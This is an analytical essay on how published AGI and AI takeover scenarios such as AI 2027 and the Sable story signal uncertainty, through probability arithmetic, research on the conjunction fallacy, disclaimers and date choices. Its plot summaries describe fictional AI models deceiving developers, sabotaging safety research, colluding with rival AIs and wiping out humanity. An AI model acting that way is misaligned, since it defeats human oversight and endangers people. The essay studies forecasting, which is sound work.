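# How published AI takeover and AGI scenarios signal their own uncertainty

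## What these scenarios are and why detail affects how likely they seem

A scenario narrative is a dated, step-by-step story of how the future might go, published as analysis. Since 2021, forecasters and AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI under human control, have written a number of these about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many end in a takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world at humanity's expense. The form borrows from both forecasts and novels. A forecast usually gives a probability for a single event, such as AGI arriving before 2030. A scenario narrative strings many events together, as a novel does, but its writers expect something like them to happen, and readers often cannot tell how much that expectation applies to any one event.

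Six works show the range of the form.

- Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 Looks Like*, told the story of AI from 2022 to 2026 one year at a time, before ChatGPT existed.
- Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, described in *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* (2025) how a company's own model could deceive its developers and seize control.
- Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, went from clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence, which is AI much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
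- The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), in *The future of AI* (2025), offered policymakers five scenarios, ranging from a stall in progress to a runaway in which AI speeds up its own improvement.
- Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), told the story of Sable, an AI that slips out of its makers' control and goes on to wipe out humanity.
- The AI Futures Project, in *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), set out how the United States and China could agree in 2029 to slow down, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040.

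The best known of these is *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its fictional Chinese rival. In 2025 OpenBrain's AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision, are still unreliable. By early 2026 a model named Agent-1 has made the company's algorithmic research 50% faster, and in February 2027 China steals its successor, Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September 2027 Agent-4 outperforms every human AI researcher, and OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress each week. The safety team then finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging the research meant to control it. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo, and a committee of company and government representatives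 must decide whether to keep using the model, with DeepCent only two months behind. In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself, the American and Chinese AIs make a secret deal, and in mid-2030 the system they designed together kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers shut Agent-4 down and start again from a model whose reasoning they can read, and superintelligence arrives in April 2028 under the control of a small group of executives and officials.

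### To predict, to explore, to recommend

Authors write such stories to predict, explore or recommend, and the purpose determines what would count as failure. *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by whether their user wants to know what will happen, what can happen, or how someone can reach a chosen target. *The field of scenarios* (Goeminne and Mutombo) matches these questions to predictive, explorative and normative thinking.

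Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story a best guess and say its goal is predictive accuracy. Some futures researchers would not call such a work a scenario. Börjeson and colleagues note that Kahn and Wiener, who helped develop the scenario method, would have rejected the word for a prediction. Börjeson and colleagues include predictions only because so many practitioners use the word that way.

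CFG's researchers wrote their scenarios to explore possible futures, starting from two uncertainties: whether AI that does AI research will bring fast or gradual progress, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors will lead. They chose the scenarios partly for their variety, so that policymakers can test a policy against each one and see where it fails.

*AI 2040* is a recommendation, and it states explicitly that it is not a best guess about the future. But it also includes a conditional forecast that if governments carried out the plan, the consequences would look roughly like those in the story. A single work can therefore serve two purposes at once, as Börjeson and colleagues observed of scenario studies in general.

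A low probability means something different for each kind of scenario. It counts against a prediction, unless every rival story of equal detail is even less likely. It is unavoidable in an exploratory set, because if CFG's ten endings are mutually exclusive, their average probability is at most 10%. A recommended future may be unlikely only because few governments are inclined to adopt the plan, which is not a reason to reject it.

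### The arithmetic of a long story

The conjunction rule of probability theory limits how likely a detailed story can be. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Every future in which both A and B happen is also a future in which A happens, so A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. The two probabilities are equal only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. This holds whether or not the events influence each other.

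For a longer chain, the chance of the whole is a product of conditional probabilities, where the conditional probability of a step is its probability given that the earlier steps have happened:

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ given S₁) × … × P(Sₙ given all earlier steps).

In a five-step version of the plot above, AI automates coding by early 2027, China steals a leading model, the next models turn out to have goals their makers did not intend, the company keeps using them anyway, and AI takes control by 2030. If we assume, for illustration, that each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of the story so far falls from 80% to 64%, 51%, 41% and finally about 33%. Although each step is likely given the ones before it, the whole story is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. With twenty steps, the chance falls to about 1%, and even if each step has a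 95% chance, it is only about 36%.

The chance of a takeover is higher than the chance of the five-step story, because a takeover could also happen in other ways. Suppose AI takes control in three out of every ten futures in which the story breaks down. That adds about 20 percentage points, so the chance of a takeover is about 53%, while the chance of the story is still 33%. Readers confuse the two figures if they dismiss takeover because the theft or the committee vote seems improbable, or if they believe in the theft and the vote because takeover seems likely.

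The usual way of writing these stories closely follows the product formula. Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023, and continued in the same way. Kokotajlo and colleagues built their later scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped the draft and started again many times. Choosing the most likely next step each time produces a coherent story, but not necessarily the most likely one. Suppose the first step has two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the 60% outcome has three equally likely continuations, each of those stories has a 20% chance. If the 40% outcome has one continuation with a 90% probability, that story has a 36% chance, but a writer who always chooses the most likely next step never reaches it. Starting over can help writers find such a path, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

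Kokotajlo claimed only that he knew of no similarly detailed story that was clearly more plausible than his 2021 one. A story can meet that standard and still have a far below 1% chance of coming true. He fully expected the real world to diverge from his account before long.

### How people judge detailed stories

Untrained judgment does not follow the conjunction rule. The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), whose paper *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* reports tests of more than 3,000 people on dozens of problems. In the most famous problem, participants read about Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller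 or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Of these, 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They committed the conjunction fallacy, which is judging a detailed combination of events more probable than one of the events it contains.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the result by resemblance. A feminist bank teller fits the description of Linda better than a bank teller does, and people report that fit when asked for a probability. When the researchers described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

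The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, in which case they made no mistake. To test this, the researchers asked 119 new participants to rate each statement separately on a nine-point scale, which gave them no reason to read the first statement so narrowly, and 82% still rated the combination higher. When the first statement was reworded as "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 57% of 75 participants favored the combination. When asked which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% of 60 chose the combination. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, the share fell to 36%. Wording and training evidently account for part of the original 85%, but many people commit the fallacy even when the question is hard to misread.

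Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. In July 1982, they put questions about the following year to 115 participants in an international forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations. The second group's average estimate was more than three times the first group's. Another question to the forecasters, about oil, gave the same pattern, as did an earlier question to students about a flood. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

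| Outcome in 1983 | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Cause added | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops 30% | Forecasters | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | Earthquake in California | 3.1% |

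The longer versions add a cause. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is *given* its cause than how likely the two are together, and that the first judgment, which is higher, raises the second. A test with heart attacks supports the importance of this link. When participants compared "Mr. F. has had one or more heart attacks" with the same statement plus "he is over 55 years old", 58% chose the longer one as more likely. When the second fact concerned a different man, Mr. G., only 29% did. A cause also raises the estimate more if the reader would not have thought of it unaided. They speculate that the oil question produced a smaller effect because a large drop in consumption brings a price rise to mind anyway. AI scenarios contain many causes that few readers would think of themselves, such as a model that sabotages safety research so that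 it can shape its own successor.

The effect is large, but it is less clear how much it shows about AI scenarios. Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so the contradiction is between the groups and not within any one person's answers. It does not show which group was closer to the truth. The invasion may have made the second group too confident, or the first group may have set its figure too low because nobody had reminded it of a way the crisis could start, in which case the detail would have corrected an oversight. Both averages were also below half a percent, so the results don't show that the story persuaded the forecasters that a rupture was coming. The researchers designed their problems to produce errors and warn that the results do not measure how common such errors are in general. A one-sentence invasion also adds much less detail than a story that runs for several fictional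 years; later experiments on imagined futures come closer to that case. Showing each group only one version does make the test realistic in one respect, since someone who reads a scenario normally sees only the detailed version.

Some changes to the question reduced the error. The researchers asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage both were over 55 and had had heart attacks. Of 147 participants, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. The error rate dropped to 25% when the survey covered 100 men and the questions asked *how many* fell into each group, and to 11% when participants also first estimated how many were over 55. Counts apparently make it easier to see that one group lies inside the other.

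Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios useful for stirring the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting bounds on its probability, but potentially very misleading as the main tool for estimating that probability. Besides the conjunction fallacy, they warned that scenarios favour an outcome reached through a series of likely steps, such as a plan's success, over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. A takeover by a scheming AI makes a good story because each move leads to the next, while a list of things that could interrupt it is dull to read. Those interruptions could include a chip shortage, a disappointing training run, a lawsuit or a safety method that happens to work, and their combined chance can be large even if each is unlikely.

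### Why authors write in detail anyway

Authors have good reasons to include detail despite these drawbacks. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, and they chose to be concrete and quantitative while conceding that this meant depicting one of many possible futures. Concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. Kokotajlo had predicted that in 2025 AI would begin to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy. Scott Alexander (2025), in *Introducing AI 2027*, checked this prediction and found that AI had reached that level about three years early.

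Writing a scenario also teaches the writer. Kokotajlo found that working through an example can make a possibility seem more or less plausible than before, and that constantly asking what would really happen made his own ignorance painfully obvious. The AI Futures Project applies the same exercise to policy under the name "scenario scrutiny", on the grounds that anyone who tries to write a detailed and plausible story in which a proposal succeeds will soon find the step that does not work. Writers can learn this way even if the finished story is unlikely and nobody else reads it.

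A story does, however, hold readers' attention better than a table of probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that Alexander, a well-known blogger, rewrote their material in an engaging style, and they credit him with the fun parts. Alexander hoped the result would make a timeline of three to five years feel plausible, or at least get people to be specific about why they disagreed. Prompting specific disagreement is easy to defend, but making the timeline feel plausible relies on a feeling that causal detail can strengthen even as it lowers the probability, as Tversky and Kahneman's estimates show.

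Some of that detail is there only because a story needs it. In the plot, for instance, the US Department of Defense hires OpenBrain in late 2026 through a particular type of procurement contract. In a side note, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit they are "not at all confident" that this is the most likely arrangement and say they chose it to be concrete. The choice hardly changes the chance of a takeover, but it lowers the chance that events will match the story, and it may give readers the impression that the authors know how the Pentagon will behave.

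Tversky and Kahneman saw that every forecaster has to balance how informative a forecast is against how likely it is to be right. A forecast that inflation will end the year between 6% and 9% can be worth more than one of 3% to 12%, although the wider range is more likely to prove right. They proposed valuing a statement by how informative it would be if true, weighted by the probability that it is true. By that measure, adding detail can make a forecast more valuable even as it becomes less likely, up to a point that scenario writers have to judge for themselves. "AI may escape human control before 2040" is far more likely to come true than a 6–4 committee vote in October 2027 followed by a takeover in 2030, but the broader forecast is harder to remember, and nobody could mark it wrong until 2040.

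## Disclaimers and statements of purpose

Most authors state before a scenario's first dated event whether they mean it as a forecast, a warning or a plan, and they usually add that the future is uncertain. Some put this statement on the first screen, and others put it in a note or on a separate page that many readers never open. Yudkowsky and Soares, for instance, discuss the status of the Sable story in *Resources for Part II*, a page of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Financial writers use such statements too. An investment research firm attached one to Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a story of economic collapse caused by AI.

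| Scenario | How its authors describe it | Where readers find this |
|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | "as realistic (to me) as I can currently manage" | Introduction to the post |
| *AI 2027*, website | "our best guess" | First screen |
| *AI 2027*, website | "one of many possible futures"; "an impossible task" | Expandable notes below the opening lines |
| *AI 2027*, PDF | "much of this is guesswork" | Preface |
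| Centre for Future Generations scenarios | "not predictive" | Methodology page |
| Sable, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | "isn't a prediction" | Online companion to the book |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction" | Note headed "What is Plan A?" |
| Citrini Research essay | "a scenario, not a prediction" | Opening paragraph |

Many people first see a short description of a scenario. For search results and link previews, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe *AI 2027* as "a research-backed AI scenario forecast", with no qualification. Caveats also get lost when readers share a scenario. When Manuel, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, shared *AI 2027* there, he summarized it with sentences copied from the first screen about the best guess and the research behind it, and left out the caveats in the notes.

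### A best guess at an impossible task

Kokotajlo and colleagues call *AI 2027* their best guess, one of many possible futures and an attempt at an impossible task, but say their goal is "predictive accuracy". These descriptions are compatible, because a forecaster can aim for accuracy and still make a best guess that is unlikely to come true. A football forecaster, for example, may think 1–1 the most likely score in a match but give it only a 12% chance.

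"Best guess" implies that the authors knew of no likelier story in similar detail, so a critic can answer by producing one. To encourage this, the AI Futures Project offers $2,500 on its *About Us* page for a high-quality alternative scenario, and it lists Clymer's takeover story among three earlier works that would have met its standard. It also offers $100 for finding an error and at least $250 for changing the authors' minds about an important forecast.

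"One of many possible futures" is a warning that the best guess isn't necessarily probable, but it doesn't include a probability. "Predictive accuracy" means that the authors chose events they expected, whether or not they liked them. This is less true of the slowdown ending, which they added because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome.

"Impossible task" is the least useful of the four. The authors compare their work to predicting how a third world war would go in 2027, except that superhuman AI is even further from anything in the historical record. This is a good reason for doubt, but it applies to any story about superhuman AI. Authors could also use it as an excuse, crediting their skill for correct predictions and blaming the difficulty of the task for wrong ones. Dated predictions limit this because anyone can count how many were wrong.

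In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), Kokotajlo guarded against hindsight by challenging anyone who would later hold its errors against his judgment to show their own 2021 scenario that was as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair test of who forecasts better, but a scenario can be more accurate than all its rivals and still be mostly wrong. The test also leaves out people who wrote nothing in 2021 because they thought such detail could not be predicted.

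On its first screen, *AI 2027* also makes a much broader forecast, that superhuman AI will have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. It introduces this forecast with a plain "we predict". The forecast doesn't depend on OpenBrain or the committee vote, so finding the plot far-fetched is not a reason to reject it.

The PDF of *AI 2027* has a different introduction. In it, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit to guesswork but immediately cite their background research, their interviews with experts and their "excellent track record in forecasting". They say they thought the finished scenario plausible, which is a weaker claim than calling it their best guess, and they leave out the remarks about many possible futures and an impossible task. Their success in forecasting four years of chatbots and chip controls is some reason to trust the scenario's early chapters,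 but a weaker reason to trust the later ones, since nobody has a record of forecasting superintelligence.

### A recommendation that contains predictions

The AI Futures Project's disclaimer for *AI 2040: Plan A* covers only the adoption of the plan, and the effects that follow "are predictions". In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander describes a similar rule for the story. America is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart America when they have something to gain.

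A critic can use this rule to decide which objections are relevant. The authors assume that an American president proposes such a deal, so the objection that no president would is irrelevant. A critic can still object that China would refuse. Alexander gives the authors' reply that China has similar fears about AI and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. A critic can also question whether the deal would work. The authors estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If the hidden share were much larger, the plan could fail even after both governments had adopted it.

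An objection can also weaken a prediction without weakening the advice. In the story, AI makes the economy grow so fast that a payment to every citizen rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The blogger Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thinks the authors are too optimistic but that the plan would still work if the economic effects were much less dramatic.

The likelihood of adoption still matters somewhat, because campaigning for a plan that no government would adopt uses up effort that could go to a less ambitious one. In its launch post, the AI Futures Project describes the plan as "plausible enough to aim for", a modest claim about probability. The project has also given a numerical estimate of that likelihood, which Kokotajlo had already changed by the time he discussed the plan on a Lawfare podcast.

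One commenter on the launch post argued that a government convinced of the danger would take over the AI companies, and said the scenario left out this possibility. As a forecast of what Washington would do, this doesn't refute the recommendation. But the commenter also doubted that a deal with China could coexist with private ownership of the companies. This objection is serious because the plan relies on both.

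The boundary between assumption and prediction is less clear later in the story, when Americans have to keep making good decisions for years. Alexander grants that readers may wonder where the political will would come from. The authors answer that voters and politicians will come to rely on trustworthy AI forecasters. This reliance could be a prediction about the plan's effects, which critics may dispute, or a further assumption of the wisdom that the authors gave America at the start.

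Zvi's general reply to complaints about unlikely events is that "a scenario without any unlikely events is itself even more unlikely." That is true of any long stretch of history. It justifies including some surprises but does not make any particular surprise more probable.

Plan A asks critics to compare it with the best existing plans, not with a "hazy but pleasant fantasy". Alexander suggests using it as a minimum standard for politicians' proposals on AI. Comparing plans is the right way to choose among them, but the best one available may still be likely to fail. The launch post acknowledges this in its subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of".

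### A known ending and an unknown path

In *Resources for Part II*, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the path they chose for Sable, like any long chain of plausible choices, is very unlikely. They claim to know the ending anyway, because many paths lead to it. *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?* quotes two comparisons from the book's introduction. We can be confident that a lottery player will lose without knowing which numbers they will choose or which will come up, and we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water even though we cannot work out where each molecule will go.

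The claim concerns a sum over all the paths that could follow if someone builds superintelligence:

P(extinction) = P(path 1) × P(extinction given path 1) + P(path 2) × P(extinction given path 2) + …

The Sable story describes a single path, which adds almost nothing to the total probability of extinction. That total is close to 1 only if extinction is nearly certain on almost all paths, weighted by likelihood. We can check that almost all paths lead to the same outcome in a lottery by counting the possible draws, and for the ice cube by using physics. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways AI could develop, so the claim that nearly all of them end in extinction needs some other support.

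*Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's companion, says that the arguments in Part I of the book "are what ultimately carry the case". The story illustrates how those arguments could fit together. It can still change the mind of a reader who believed that software had no conceivable way to defeat humanity, because that reader must either find a flaw in this particular way or become less confident. But the story is not evidence that most paths end like Sable's.

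Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten stories, or a hundred, might be more convincing, but that would depend on how the writers chose them. A hundred stories chosen because they end in extinction would show that there are many ways to get there, but not what share of all possible paths end that way. Stories by skeptics would make the collection more balanced, and Yudkowsky and Soares invite unpersuaded readers to write their own. In their experience, the optimistic stories assume that AI will be unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the goals its makers intend, or unrealistically powerless. Part I sets out to prove that those assumptions are unrealistic, so the exercise leads back to the original disagreement.

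Lawfare's review of the book says the authors have not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. A reassuring answer to any of these questions could open up many paths that end differently. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables, a long story about Sable and vague theoretical arguments where readers would expect evidence. The disclaimer answers the complaint about Sable, since the authors do not offer the story as proof, but it leaves the theoretical arguments as the only support for the book's claims.

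Separating the path from the ending also makes the forecast hard to test in advance. The paper lists three other ways the story could start. Researchers could make a breakthrough in how AI learns; progress could stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm; or AI could improve gradually, with no breakthrough, until it can push humans aside. Almost any course AI takes over the next decade would fit one of these, so the pace of progress alone would be little evidence for or against the forecast. Evidence about how hard alignment is, or how much power AI systems could gain, would still be relevant.

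### The Citrini essay and the stock market

Citrini Research describes its essay, published on February 22, 2026, as "a scenario, not a prediction". It then says that its only aim is to model a neglected possibility and that it hopes to prepare readers for "left tail risks", which are unlikely but very bad outcomes. The rest is written as a memo from June 2028. By then, according to Fortune (2026), AI has displaced so many white-collar workers that unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38%. The essay ends by returning to February 2026 and again treating the crash as a risk to prepare for, according to the podcast Askwho Casts AI.

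Share prices fell that week. The newsletter writer Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reported that IBM lost nearly 13% and the investment firm KKR 9%, and that 16 million people read the essay on the social network X. It is uncertain how much the essay contributed to the falls. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested only that a piece of self-published fiction may have been part of the cause. It also noted that fears about AI had set off several waves of selling over the previous year. The timing suggests a link, but investors were already nervous, and individual companies' shares also fall for unrelated reasons.

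Even if the essay did cause selling, investors need not have ignored the label, because share prices reflect risks as well as expectations. Suppose a crash like the one in the story would cut a share's value by 38%, and the essay raises an investor's credence in such a crash from 1% to 4%. That investor would then value the share about 1% less while still taking the label at face value. A drop of 13% is harder to explain this way. Even if the crash would make the company worthless, credence in it would have to rise by about 13 percentage points. Some investors may also have sold because they expected others to sell, even if they didn't believe the story.

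Professional critics treated the essay as a forecast. Fortune reported that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, used current economic data to rebut it. Linas objected that the economy would have to change 10 to 12 times faster than it ever has, and that everything that normally limits such a crisis would have to fail at once. Its authors had already called a crash a tail risk, so showing that one is unlikely does not refute them. But investors need to know whether the probability is 5% or 0.05%, and "not a prediction" is compatible with both.

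In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to that of listeners to Orson Welles's *War of the Worlds*, a 1938 radio play in the form of news reports about a Martian invasion. Announcers said several times that it was a drama, and by Krugman's account thousands panicked anyway, although media historians dispute how widespread the panic was. In both cases the disclaimer took up a few sentences, while the rest imitated a format the audience was used to believing, such as a news bulletin or a research memo. Anyone who tuned in late or saw only a screenshot could have missed the disclaimer.

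### Disclaimers that help readers judge the story

One way to test a disclaimer is to ask whether it could introduce any story about the future. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's remark that "Nobody has a crystal ball", from his endorsement on the *AI 2027* website, could do so, as could the statement that events may turn out differently. Such remarks are true and may make a reader more careful, but they give no reason to trust one part of a story more than another.

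The AI Futures Project explains on its *About Us* page why its role-playing exercises begin in April 2027. That is the last point in *AI 2027* that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Until then, the authors think major government intervention is unlikely, and they doubt that any company's security will be good enough to stop China. After that, they expect governments to consider extreme moves. By this account, the automation of coding and the theft of Agent-2 are more robust predictions than Agent-4's sabotage, the committee vote or either ending. The exercises also show how widely events could vary from the same starting point. Most end with superintelligence, which sometimes follows human intentions and sometimes doesn't, and a few end in world war. This is the authors' most useful caveat about the plot, but people can read the story without seeing it because it appears on a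 separate page, in a description of the exercises.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they set the Sable story as early as possible because the near future is easier to write about. They are uncertain when such events might happen, so the early date is not a forecast. They also call the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic" than the true future, which they expect to be full of strange details that no reader would accept in fiction. This unusual admission means they left out realistic kinds of detail to keep the story believable. In the review *Plan A by AI 2040*, a reader likewise expects that scenario's world to be easier to understand and relate to than the one we will actually get.

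The Centre for Future Generations warns of a bias in its choice of scenarios. Its researchers left out futures in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse matters more to policymakers. Without that explanation, a reader might conclude from the number of scenarios involving misuse that misuse is the normal result. The researchers also disclose that they considered assigning likelihoods to the scenarios but decided against it, and that their group of 20 outside experts may lack some perspectives. These disclosures are all in the methodology, which a busy policymaker is unlikely to read.

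Kokotajlo came close to this kind of disclosure in the introduction to *What 2026 Looks Like*. He said he had made things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that at numerous points he had kept a development he found implausible because he could think of nothing better. He did not list those points there, so a reader starting the story knew it had weak parts but not which ones.

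## Dates and probabilities: how the story relates to its authors' forecasts

A forecast of when AI will automate AI research spreads probability over many years, but a story needs a single date. It also needs one set of goals for the AI, one speed of progress and one response from the US government. How the authors chose each of these from the range of possibilities determines what readers can infer about the authors' real expectations.

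Kokotajlo's rule for *What 2026 Looks Like* was that he knew of no similarly detailed story that was clearly more plausible. This rule compares whole stories, so readers can't tell from it how far off a date could be before he would be surprised.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described a looser procedure in the August 2026 AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, but they never worked out exactly what they were optimizing for. On the points they thought most important, such as the timeline, whether the AIs would be misaligned, and how involved the government would get, they tried to depict what they considered most likely. They then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Lifland added that, for the timeline, people could debate whether "most likely" should mean the median date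 or the modal year, which differed by the time the scenario came out.

### Why the story takes place in 2027

The year came from Kokotajlo, whose median date for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting in 2024. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to plan many steps and correct its own mistakes. Companies had done little training aimed at this weakness, so a few more orders of magnitude might be enough to fix it. Kokotajlo also knew of no benchmark on which AI would reach the maximum score later than 2027 if the trend continued.

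By April 2025, when the scenario appeared, Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would be annoying. Lifland gives the same practical reason, saying that the team could adjust the story's computing power figures fairly easily, but that moving the main events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of a nearly finished draft.

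The other authors expected AGI later. Lifland's median was about 2031, down from the mid-2030s a year earlier. In *What Is AI 2040?*, a consulting company's guide to the project's later scenario, Ryuta Hamamoto (2026) reports that the medians of all the authors except Kokotajlo ranged from 2031 to 2035. Lifland has said that they accepted 2027 because they found it plausible and because the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view rather than a compromise. He thinks giving one person the final say works better than design by committee, although he has since conceded that he could reasonably have pushed for a date between their views. He also gave some weight to telling people that drastic change could come very soon.

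These medians are for AGI. The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), published with the scenario, gives three estimates of when an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder, will arrive. This is an AI that can do the coding work of an AI company's best engineer much faster and more cheaply. In the story, it arrives in March 2027. According to Dan Schwarz's *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, the forecasters were Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and a five-person team at Schwarz's forecasting company, FutureSearch. Jurkovic and FutureSearch helped write the timelines forecast but not the scenario.

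| Forecaster | Median date for a superhuman coder | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

None of the three has a median of 2027. But the AI Futures Project also points out that 2027 is one of the most likely years in all of its model-based forecasts. (The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) later put full coding automation three to five years further away than the earlier model had.)

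### The modal year and the median date

A year can be the most likely one for an event even if the event will probably happen later. Suppose a forecaster, starting in 2026, gives the following probabilities for the arrival of a superhuman coder.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
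| 2028 | 15% | 43% |
| 2029 | 11% | 54% |
| 2030 | 8% | 62% |
| Later or never | 38% | – |

The modal year is 2027, because its 20% chance is the highest of any single year. The median is 2029, because the running total passes 50% then. This forecaster can truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 72% chance that the coder arrives after 2027 or not at all. Arrival after 2030, or never, is almost twice as likely as arrival in 2027. The mean could be much later than the median. If the coder is certain to arrive eventually and the dates after 2030 average 2045, the mean is about 2034.

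AI forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape because an event can't happen earlier than today but can be delayed for decades. On AXRP, Lifland gave a more specific reason. AI companies have been increasing their computing power and research staff at rates they can't sustain into the 2030s. If AI has not automated research by the time this growth slows, each later year will bring less progress, and so a smaller chance of reaching the milestone.

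The original timelines model also produces a cluster of early dates. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the time horizon would grow exponentially as companies put more into AI, with every doubling needing the same amount of progress. He gave another 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling needs less progress than the one before, and 10% to growth slower than exponential. Superexponential growth could bring full coding automation by 2026 or early 2027. The other two possibilities put it later, so combining all three produces the early cluster and a long tail of later dates.

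The dates are very sensitive to how much each doubling shrinks. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each of the following ones takes 90% as long as the last. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

6 + 6 × 0.9 + 6 × 0.9² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

so the time horizon becomes infinite after five years. If each doubling takes 99% as long as the last, the same sum gives 50 years. Lifland's model measures progress by computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, and not by months, but the arithmetic is the same. To choose the rate of shrinkage, he asked himself how much harder it is for AI to go from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks than from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. He also gave some weight to fitting past data. The wide ranges in the forecast are therefore appropriate, since a small change in an intuitive judgment can move the date by decades.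 The critic titotal later attacked this part of the model in detail.

### Whether the modal year misleads

One critic found it a bit disingenuous to use the most likely year, 2027, rather than 2029 or 2030, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's 2031. The critic also worried that if 2027 passed without superhuman AI, people might dismiss the authors as technologists who are always wrong, and overlook a danger only a few years further away.

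Lifland replied that the modal year is a fair choice as long as it lies between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles of the forecast and the authors are open about having chosen it. The story's date falls within that range by Alexander's description. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that only about one future in five moves that fast or faster, which would put the date at about the 20th percentile. The date falls outside the range on the forecast by FutureSearch, which did not write the story. FutureSearch's 80% range starts in 2027, which puts the date at about the 10th percentile.

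The authors disclosed the gap between their medians and the story in the website's first footnote and in Alexander's post, so anyone who read either could discount the date. But many more people will have seen the 2027 in the title than the footnote. They could easily assume that the authors expected superhuman AI that year, which for most of the authors was wrong by at least four years.

Another defence is that people should hear about a serious danger that could arrive soon, even if it probably won't. This is a good reason to write about 2027. A city might plan for a flood that has a 20% chance of coming in the next three years. But the argument relies on how bad the outcome would be, so it would justify an early date even if a later year were more likely. It supports writing a warning, whereas the authors described their story as a best guess.

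### Why the likeliest steps give too calm a story

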